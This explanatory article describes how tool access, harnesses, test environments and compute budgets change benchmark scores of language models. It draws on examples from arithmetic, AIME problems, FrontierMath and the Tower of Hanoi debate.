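# How tool access and the test environment change measured AI ability

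## What does it mean to give a model tools in a test?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually an accuracy, the share of tasks the model got right. In tests of most early language models, the model received one question and gave one answer. Many tests now also let the model run calculations, search the web, edit files or work for hours on a computer, and its score depends on which of these the testers allowed.

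A *tool* is a program that the model can call during a task, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter (a program that runs code the model has written). The model only produces text, so it cannot run these programs itself. The *harness* is the software that sends the model its prompt, tells it which tools are available, runs its calls and returns the results. Many papers call it a scaffold. The *environment* is the machine, files, network and limits within which the model's actions take effect. An *affordance* is anything the test setting allows the model to do or use, such as a tool, a network connection or another hour of work. A test's *tool configuration* is its full set of tools, harness, environment and limits.

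The environment needs its own name because what a model writes can differ from its effect on the environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking system that finishes by announcing that a flight is booked. The test should check whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that testing an "agent", a model working through many tool calls, means testing the harness and the model together.

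### One tool call, step by step

*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) defines tool use purely in terms of text. The model generates particular words that trigger a program, and the program's output goes back to the model as input. For example, if a test allows a calculator and asks for 482,917 × 639,254, the model can write the words that call the calculator, then receive the product as text and use it in its answer.

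1. The harness puts a description of the calculator into the prompt beside the question: its name, a line on what it does, and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of an answer. In the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, such a request has a name, a set of arguments and an identifier. Here the name would be "multiply" and the arguments 482917 and 639254.
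3. The harness detects the request and runs the multiplication. The model does nothing during this step.
4. The harness adds the result, 308706623918, to the conversation as text.
5. The model continues from the longer conversation. It either writes another request, which sends the process back to step 2, or gives its answer. Harnesses commonly cap the number of rounds.

Each step can go wrong separately. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured four of the possible failures on computer-generated arithmetic, sequence and puzzle problems. GPT-5 made successful calls 94.2% of the time, chose the correct tool 89.1% of the time, wrote correct code 91.3% of the time and interpreted the result correctly 88.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, made successful calls 41.2% of the time and interpreted the result correctly 32.1% of the time. So a model that is offered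 a tool may not gain the ability the tool is meant to provide. This was even clearer a few years ago, when testers often introduced tools through a few examples in the prompt. Across more than 340 experiments of that kind, Jacovi and his colleagues generally found no gain over the same models without tools. Developers have since trained models specifically to make tool calls, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

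A list or count of tool calls can wrongly suggest that tools did work the model did itself. LangChain's documentation gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini was asked "119 times 8 minus 20" and told to leave all the mathematics to the tools. The model sent two requests at once, one to multiply 119 by 8 and one to add −20 to 952. The number 952 is correct, but no tool had produced it yet, so the model had done the multiplication itself.

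### One multiplication under four configurations

The same product tests different skills depending on what the model may do on the way to it.

In the answer-only configuration, the model must write the twelve digits straight off. The two ends of the number are fairly easy: rounding gives the leading digits, and the final 8 follows from 7 × 4. The middle is the trouble. The digit in the hundred-thousands column draws on six pairs of digits and on the carries from every column to its right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traced the failure of language models here to their standard training, which does not lead them to learn such long-range dependencies, and *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) cites abundant evidence that models without written steps generally cannot do multi-digit multiplication. Even addition is hard in this form. Bie, Dick and colleagues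 (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models released in 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and "write just the answer", with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell significantly below 100% for every model that had no code interpreter, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. What an answer-only test measures is calculation inside the network, with no scratch paper. (The instruction alone may not secure this. Many recent models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and a strict answer-only test has to switch that off.)

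Written reasoning gives the model the scratch paper. It can multiply 482,917 by 4, by 50, by 200 and so on, write down six partial products and add them up. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks this school method into very small operations: multiply two digits, add a carry, pick out a digit, put a digit on the left. The text the model has already written serves as what *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls external working memory. The test now measures how faithfully the model carries out a long procedure, and small error rates compound. Our product needs 36 single-digit multiplications. If each had an independent 1% chance of error, all 36 would be right only about 70% of the time. This calculation is an illustration, but Bie and colleagues did find that borderline carries in addition fail roughly independently.

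*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports a slip of this sort. Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79, wrote the correct partial products 558 and 4,340, and then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The wording of the prompt can matter too. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a model got one of three products right by default and all three when the prompt included a worked method, though three products are too few to measure the effect.

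A test no longer measures arithmetic when the model has a calculator. If the question only asks for the product of two six-digit numbers, the model has to do little more than recognise that the tool applies, copy the numbers into the request and copy the twelve-digit answer out. A word problem with the same numbers would still test whether the model can work out what to multiply.

A code interpreter does the same job here with a one-line program, `print(482917 * 639254)`. It differs from a calculator when a task needs a procedure rather than a single operation. The test then measures how well the model turns a question into a correct program. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* notes that the computed result is exact, but the model still has to reason at a different step. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a code interpreter, its remaining addition errors came from failing to use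 the tool or miscopying its output.

Srivastava and colleagues ran GPT-5 under several of these configurations. Their problems are not our six-digit product, so only the pattern carries over.

| GPT-5 accuracy on *BeyondBench* | No tools | Calculator | Code interpreter | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 82.4% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| Sorting | 87.2% | 87.4% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
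| Sudoku (9×9) | 12.3% | 12.8% | 67.2% | 12.4% |

The calculator and the code interpreter work equally well for multiplication, but the calculator is nearly useless for sorting and Sudoku. Web search adds almost nothing on any task, because the benchmark generates new problems whose answers are not online.

The model also loses this gain when the tool is taken away. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) had Qwen3 models work through one stage of a symbolic problem with code execution, then switched execution off but left the whole history in view. Accuracy on the next step was between 0% and 0.4%, about what guessing would give.

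### The four groups of affordances

Tools are the affordance that test reports mention most readily, but there are three other groups.

Memory and context handling determines what text the model can see at each step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the harness keeps some of the earlier text and drops or summarises the rest. Some harnesses also let the model store notes in a file.

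Network access is a property of the test environment, separate from having a search tool. A model with a code interpreter on an internet-connected machine can download a web page even if it has no search tool.

Computing resources and time include the number of tokens the model may generate, the number of rounds, the time allowed, the machine's processors and memory, and the budget. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they produce before answering. How much this setting changes a score is hard to predict. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests the translation of advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. At a lower effort setting, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 61.9% to 59.8% and Claude Fable 5's stayed at 53.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost a substantial part of their scores. Each company defines its own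 effort levels, so "high" for one model does not match "high" for another.

The groups can partly replace one another, so their effects are easy to miss. The same benchmark includes runs in which Gemini worked without an interactive tool for trying out Lean code. On the 34 problems that Gemini solved both with and without the tool, median spending rose by a factor of about 1.84 when it was missing. Failed runs on this benchmark commonly continue until the budget is gone, so under a tighter budget, removing the tool would probably have lowered Gemini's score.

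### What a published score fixes

A compact way to keep track of all this is to write a score as

$$S(\text{model},\ \text{tools},\ \text{harness},\ \text{environment},\ \text{tasks})$$

with limits on time and computing counted under the environment. A published figure has a value in all five places even when the headline names only the model. "No tools" is a value. So is a ten-line script that sends questions and stores replies, which is a harness, if a thin one.

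The less obvious parts of a test setup vary more than one might expect. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. The marking rule is also part of the task. Bie and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it, even alongside a wrong one. The same model can also behave differently depending on the hosting service. Epoch AI found one service that failed to pass on the effort setting for the open model GPT-OSS, so all three levels performed alike. Outside results collected under a single benchmark name generally do not share a harness, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes of the external scores in Epoch AI's own database.

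*S* can also be a rating of quality instead of an accuracy. *The Endless Exam* (2026) has models produce mathematical constructions and rates their quality. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.90 without tools and 143.16 with code and web access. It produced a valid construction for all 69 problems both times, so a test that recorded only validity would have shown no difference.

A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages. On *BeyondBench*, GPT-5 averaged 83.6% with all tools and 66.8% with none, a drop of 16.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives this as a decline of "16.81%", but in relative terms the score fell by about 20%. A *confidence interval* is a range around a score that allows for chance, because a different sample of tasks or another run would have given a somewhat different score. GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, has only 198 questions, so a score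 of 77% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly six percentage points either way. Epoch AI saw one model's score on this benchmark range from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings, and rightly declined to call the differences significant.

Narrow intervals around two models' scores don't make the scores comparable if the models were tested in different configurations. On the *BeyondBench* leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 83.57% and GPT-OSS-120B scores 75.99%. Their intervals are far apart, and Srivastava and colleagues take the comparison as evidence of "genuine capability differences". But according to a note under the table, the GPT-5 results include tools, while the GPT-OSS row matches that model's results without them. The paper's appendix has averages for both models under the same conditions. Without tools, GPT-5 averages 66.8% and GPT-OSS-120B about 76.1%, so GPT-5 trails by about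 nine points instead of leading by seven and a half. With all tools, GPT-5 averages 83.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 83.2%, a difference of less than half a point.

The central problem in measuring ability with or without tools is that a score may reflect the model or what the test gave or denied it. On the combinatorial problems of *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 18.5% without Python and 70.5% with it. Neither number can be called the model's "real" ability without specifying what claim the score is meant to support.

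Comparing runs with and without tools isolates the effect of the tools only if nothing else changed between the runs. On *BeyondBench*, GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, went from 38.1% without tools to 82.0% with all of them, almost level with GPT-5. On the easy problems, a calculator alone raised its score from 58.3% to 62.4% and a code interpreter alone raised it to 71.8%. All the tools together raised it to 96.2%, a surprisingly large gain compared with those from the two individual tools. In a separate experiment in the paper, GPT-5-nano rose from 52% to 96% as its reasoning budget went from minimal to high. If the runs with all tools also used more reasoning effort, some of the gain that the paper attributes to tools came from longer reasoning.

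## How much do mathematics and reasoning scores rise when a model can run code?

Access to a code interpreter has changed models' scores on competition mathematics by anywhere from −8 to +19 percentage points. A large gain often means that short programs can answer many of the questions, but it can also mean that the testers changed something else at the same time, such as how long the model could work.

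### What the interpreter takes over

Besides arithmetic, an interpreter can take over symbolic algebra, enumeration (going through every case) and the checking of guesses.

Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students) shows the algebra. It rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the old and new curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report that the developer xAI paid for, outlines how language models solve it. They write down the equation of the rotated curve, substitute y = x² − 4, and arrive at

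$$3x^4 + 2\sqrt{3}\,x^3 - 25x^2 - 6\sqrt{3}\,x + 40 = 0.$$

An interpreter with an algebra package can do the substitution and solve the quartic, though the model still has to set up the rotation. A clever contestant can avoid the quartic by noticing that, because the parabola is symmetric, this rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The crossing point therefore lies on that line, which leaves only the quadratic x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. A model with an interpreter has little need for this shortcut.

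Enumeration changes a problem much more. Problem 15 of the same contest concerns ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶ = 729. How many of them make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187? In the independent tests that Epoch AI drew on in 2025, no model had solved this even once. With Python it takes three lines:

```python
from collections import Counter
r = Counter(a**3 % 2187 for a in range(1, 730))
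print(sum(r[x] * r[y] * r[-(x + y) % 2187] for x in r for y in r))
```

The second line counts how many values of *a* give each remainder when 2,187 divides their cube. The third goes through all pairs of remainders and counts the values that complete each pair to a multiple of 2,187. The program prints 885735. (The contest asked only for the last three digits.)

Solving the problem by hand takes some number theory that the program did not need. A cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so the sum can meet the condition only if exactly one number is a multiple of 3 and the other two leave remainders 1 and 2 on division by 3, or if all three are multiples of 3. If exactly one is, there are 243 choices for it and 243 for the number with remainder 1, and a fact about cubes modulo powers of 3 then fixes the last number. With six possible orders, that gives 6 × 243² = 354,294 triples.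 If all three are, the solver divides out the 3s and repeats the argument on smaller numbers, which gives another 531,441. The total is again 885,735.

Code helps much less with a problem used as an example in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist. In the problem, which comes from the Hungarian high-school competition KöMaL, a grasshopper jumps around on the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. The task is to determine whether its jumps can also take every whole-number length exactly once. A program can search for long paths that obey the rules, but every run stops after finitely many jumps, and the question is about an infinite path.

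The answer is yes. After any finite number of jumps, the grasshopper can reach the smallest number it has missed by jumping to a very distant number and then back to the missed one. If the distant number is far enough away, both jumps are longer than all earlier ones, and their lengths differ because the grasshopper returns to a different number from the one it left. To use the smallest missing length *d*, it jumps to another distant number and then *d* further. If it alternates these two steps forever, it lands on every number and uses every length. An interpreter could check the first thousand rounds, but the solution depends on seeing that a distant enough number always exists. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader solved the problem, but the essay reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of early 2025, consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong in a chat window.

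### Early gains with GPT-4

Having a model write its working as a program goes back to methods such as PAL (program-aided language models) and "program of thoughts". *ToolLibGen* (2025) found that program of thoughts does not always beat ordinary written reasoning, and concluded that a code interpreter is not sufficient by itself.

The best-known early result came from *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 with OpenAI's Code Interpreter on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. According to The Decoder, the model scored 69.7% with the interpreter alone and 84.3% with self-checking and voting added. The researchers told it to check each answer with code and try again if the check failed, then took a vote among several answers to each question, giving more weight to those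 that had passed.

GPT-4 had the interpreter in both tests, so those 14.6 points came from how it used the tool and how many attempts it made. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 53.9% to 84.3%. GPT-4 scored well above 53.9% with the plain interpreter, so this larger rise presumably combines the effect of having the tool with the effect of checking and voting.

### Should a model take the AIME with Python?

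In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and reported that, with Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 98.4% (OpenAI, 2025). These are averages over single attempts. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts, both models scored 100%. OpenAI warned that the results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access".

AiNews gives o4-mini's score without tools as 92.7%. Python raised it by 6.8 points to 99.5%, out of a possible gain of 7.3. The contest has 30 questions a year, so o4-mini got about two wrong each time it took the full set without Python, and about one wrong in every seven times with it. If a model can't solve Problem 15 without code, solving that one problem with code adds 3.3 points.

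Epoch AI argues that developers should not report mathematics contest scores from models that can run code. xAI had published higher scores for Grok 4 with Python on the AIME and HMMT, both high-school contests. The setters of both contests write problems for people working by hand and do not intend them to stay difficult for someone who can program. Epoch AI gives Problem 15 as its example, and I find no good answer to its argument if the score is supposed to show mathematical skill.

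The tool-allowed score is still useful for other purposes. A contest organiser worried about cheating needs to know what a contestant with a phone could get from ChatGPT. o4-mini could run Python there, so the tool-free score would understate the risk. OpenAI offered the 99.5% as an example of how well the model uses tools. That is fair, but a benchmark on which nearly every answer is right cannot separate good tool users from excellent ones. Epoch AI does not object to code in general, and it allows Python on FrontierMath, its own mathematics benchmark.

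### The o3-mini discrepancy on FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When OpenAI (2025) announced o3-mini in January, its chart showed a score of about 9% without tools. OpenAI also reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of the most challenging tier, when run at high reasoning effort and prompted to use Python. It called these numbers provisional. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch AI then tested o3-mini at high effort in its own harness and got 11%.

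OpenAI's score with Python was more than three times its score without tools, but Python may not explain all of the difference. Epoch AI's harness also had Python, and its result was only about two points above OpenAI's tool-free score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for OpenAI's higher score with Python: a stronger harness, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems.

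The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's own run used 290. A score of 32% on the 180 means about 58 correct answers. If the larger set kept the earlier problems, apart from at most ten that Epoch AI made public, at least 48 of those answers would count there too. The model would then score over 16% on the larger set, even if it failed every other problem.

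The gap is probably due mainly to the greater computing used in OpenAI's run. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had access to the reasoning from that high-scoring run and called it extremely long in a comment on the essay. The model questioned its own reasoning, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it was confident. Epoch AI's harness allowed much less reasoning. Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold, to the current one million, in November 2025 because models kept running out, so o3-mini probably had about 100,000 tokens. Gülen (2025) reports a similar gap for the larger o3, with OpenAI claiming 25% and Epoch AI measuring about 10%, and says OpenAI's research chief had attributed the higher figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings".

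Commenters on the essay also suggested that OpenAI had tested a stronger internal version of o3-mini, or had tuned its system to the benchmark. On the first possibility, Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get a score like OpenAI's from the model. On the second, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50. Training on those solutions should have raised the released model's score in Epoch AI's run as well, whereas a harness tuned to the problems would have raised only OpenAI's own result. There is no direct evidence for either possibility, and OpenAI's announcement gives too little detail to work out how much Python contributed.

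Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on the same 290 FrontierMath problems in Epoch AI's harness. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Several models had correctly answered one of the old public problems as written, but Epoch AI had misstated it. The new version has 338 problems, 43 of them in the hardest tier, and its scores are not comparable with those on the old version. Models may still run Python, for up to 30 seconds per call.

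### Gains on harder problems

Two studies ran the same models on the same problems with and without code. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) built PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python helpful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them for testing. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 500 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection that also supplied most of PYMATH.

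| Model | Problem set | Without code | With code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | PYMATH | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | PYMATH | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| o4-mini | PYMATH | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| GPT-5 | PYMATH | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | PYMATH | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PYMATH | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | PYMATH | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
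| Qwen3-4B | Omni-MATH | 30.8% | 35.8% | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Omni-MATH | 34.8% | 32.0% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | Omni-MATH | 17.4% | 17.4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | Omni-MATH | 63.8% | 64.6% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Omni-MATH | 68.4% | 60.0% | −8.4 |

Most of the changes are small, but GPT-5.4's drop in score is probably too large to be chance with 500 problems. Li and colleagues suggest that code helps only when the model first turns the problem into a correct procedure. They also found that models with Python often wrote less in total on the harder problems, because short programs replaced long written reasoning. If GPT-5.4 did this, it may have skipped some useful reasoning.

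Models do not always use the tools they are given. On PYMATH, Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, so GPT-5 answered about a quarter of its "with code" problems without running code.

These pairs are only weak evidence on whether running code helps less as models improve. On PYMATH, it raised o4-mini's score by 19.3 points and GPT-5's by 4.4, and GPT-5 already scored higher without code than o4-mini did with it. But GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than either, gained only 2.4 points. Models seem to gain most when they are good enough to write the right program but still make many mistakes without one.

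Published comparisons of scores with and without tools often combine code with other tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, AiNews lists o4-mini at 14.28% without tools and 17.70% with Python and web browsing. These scores don't show how much of the 3.4-point gain came from code, and a model that can browse might also find the answers online.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raise accuracy on questions a program can answer, but also make comparisons with tool-free reasoning more sensitive to the prompt's wording. A difference of one or two points under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that code helped or hurt.

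### Does running code make the reasoning worse?

Megagon Labs reports that running code raised models' accuracy by up to 19.3 points in a study by Fatahi Bayat and her colleagues there, which was accepted at ACL 2026. In direct comparisons, however, reasoning done without tools won up to 41.5% more often. Final-answer accuracy does not reveal this kind of difference, because a model can reach the right answer by a poor argument.

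To make those comparisons, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues showed GPT-5 two solutions by the same model, one with code and one without, in random order. They used only problems with correct final answers, and asked GPT-5 to pick the solution with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy or calculation. They also measured what share of a reference solution's steps were missing from each solution, and had a separate model trained to grade mathematical steps score each one.

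On average, the solutions written without tools did slightly better on all three measures. GPT-5 preferred them 52.4% of the time. They omitted 46.2% of the reference steps and scored 76.7% on step correctness, compared with 48.8% and 71.1% for the solutions that used code. With code, the models made fewer calculation errors but more errors of logic and assumption. The researchers call this "tool-induced myopia", meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

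But the two headline figures come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and GPT-5 preferred o4-mini's solutions with code 50.9% of the time. The 41.5% appears to come from GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without code won 58.6% to 41.4%, or about 41.5% more often. That model's accuracy fell when it had code. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain in accuracy, and GPT-5 preferred its solutions with code 58.6% of the time. So in these comparisons, the two models that gained most from the interpreter did not reason worse with it.

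The study also found that the tool-free solution won more often on problems where the model had made many tool calls. The calls may have caused this, but models probably also make more calls on problems that they find hard to reason through. A manual check found the myopia in 54.3% of solutions, but the researchers checked only solutions that their other measures had flagged as suspicious, so the figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall.

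Whether replacing a derivation with code counts as bad reasoning also depends on the problem. A program that covers every triple fully justifies the answer to Problem 15 above, even though it omits all the number theory. But checking a million of the grasshopper's jumps with a program proves nothing about the infinite path. The count of missing steps penalises both solutions, and the researchers acknowledge that it can be too harsh on valid solutions that take a different route from the reference solution.

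GPT-4.1 was also told to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. In 52.7% of comparisons, GPT-5 preferred these solutions to the ordinary ones with code, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 scored without an interpreter.

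## When did a lack of tools make models look incapable?

Without the right tool, a system can look less capable than it is on a task that needs hundreds of simple steps in a row. On one such task, two frontier models solved at most 3% of problems unaided and at least 88% when they could run code. Most of the public argument, however, has been about the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that reasoning models stopped solving it at around eight disks. The models had no code interpreter, and critics replied that a few lines of code solve the puzzle at any size. The test's design did cause some of the reported failures, but it less easily explains the one at eight disks.

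### The puzzle and the collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the second. The shortest solution therefore moves *N* − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the *N* − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(*N*) is the number of moves, then

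$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1.$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives M(*N*) + 1 = 2(M(*N* − 1) + 1). So M(*N*) + 1 doubles with every extra disk, starting from 2, and

$$M(N) = 2^N - 1.$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The same argument also works as a program:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
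        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

Shojaee and colleagues asked models to write out every move. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked each move, and a single illegal move failed the attempt, though the solution didn't have to be the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon scored close to zero. The same pattern appeared in three other puzzles: Checker Jumping (swapping two groups of pieces along a line), River Crossing and Blocks World. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, then wrote less as they neared the size where their accuracy collapsed, even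 though most of them had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, as pseudocode much like the program above. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models' trouble lay in carrying out a known method. The researchers got the same result with Checker Jumping, but it is weaker evidence because their pseudocode tries one move after another and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

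### Which of the objections held up?

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Claude Opus largely wrote. The Decoder reports that Alex Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025) quotes a post in which Lawsen says he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when people took it seriously. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, uses this to dismiss the reply altogether, but it did contain a correct objection.

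The correct objection concerns River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the Apple test had marked models wrong on impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

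The objection about length was only partly right. In the first version, Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole move list again at every step, and used the wrong number of tokens per move. The corrected version uses 10 tokens per move. Eight disks then need about 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, both well within the limit of 64,000, so the limit does not explain a collapse at eight. Fifteen disks need about 328,000, so no model could have given the full list. The Apple researchers have removed all results above twelve disks.

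Lawsen also suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That could explain some unfinished lists, but not illegal moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the required answer explained the failures. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for only the next few moves, and then sent a new prompt from the resulting position. The model no longer had to produce one long answer, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often going back and forth with legal moves that got them no closer to the goal.

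The same study found that Gemini did very well on River Crossing once the researchers removed the impossible cases. It reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The model could therefore write a long list of moves without an error, but the list can be very repetitive. Two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly until everyone is across, without ever separating an actor from their agent. The hardest version was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to produce.

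Small errors may explain much of the collapse, because they compound over many moves, as they do in long multiplication. A model that made independent errors on 0.1% of moves would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time but the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the decline matched what an accumulation of small random errors would produce, and the paper concludes that reasoning had not failed.

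This can't fully explain the Apple results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. A fixed error rate per move would not produce that difference, except by chance. The randomness that models normally use in choosing words doesn't explain the results either. When Shojaee and colleagues switched it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine.

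### What happens when the model can run code?

Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable estimate. The blogger 0x4d44 describes an informal trial in *One bad apple*. Given Apple's prompt with 15 disks, Claude wrote a program, ran it and saved the 32,767 moves to a file.

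The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued that a language model with a simple code interpreter can do the kind of reasoning the Apple paper was about. He also asked why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT include an interpreter. He is clearly right if the claim is about what ChatGPT's users can get done.

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor task for testing this idea, because its program is in every textbook. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, which first appeared in February 2026, uses randomly generated problems instead. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

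The task is to recover a hidden rule one piece at a time. The rule turns a row of bits (0s and 1s) into a single bit. Each of its many terms uses three of the same 12 bits and gives 1 only if all three are 1. Each term also has a switch that turns it on or off. The rule's answer is 1 if an odd number of the active terms give 1. The model gets the first *g* terms, where *g* is the depth, and 32 new rows with their answers. In these rows, the next term is on and all later ones are off. The model has to name the three bits that the next term uses. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

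Suppose the model knows two terms, one on bits 1, 2 and 3 and one on bits 2, 5 and 7. In one of the new rows, every bit except 7 and 11 is 1, and the answer is 0. The first known term gives 1 and the second gives 0. Because the answer is 0, an even number of terms must give 1, so the unknown term must also give 1. All three of its bits are therefore 1 in this row, which rules out bits 7 and 11. Enough rows of this kind leave only the three correct bits.

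Greater depth adds more work but doesn't make it conceptually harder. About half the known terms are on in any row, so at depth 255 the model has to check roughly 4,000 terms across the 32 rows. A single mistake in a row reverses what that row appears to show.

The researchers first tested four small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters, at depths from 0 to 31. Without tools, every model that could do the task got worse as depth increased, and even the best was close to guessing at depth 31. With code, the larger of the two reasoning models was nearly perfect at the greater depths, and the smaller one stayed highly accurate. The two models not trained for long reasoning also improved, but their accuracy still fell with depth.

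A later revision of the paper adds GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort:

| Correct answers | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

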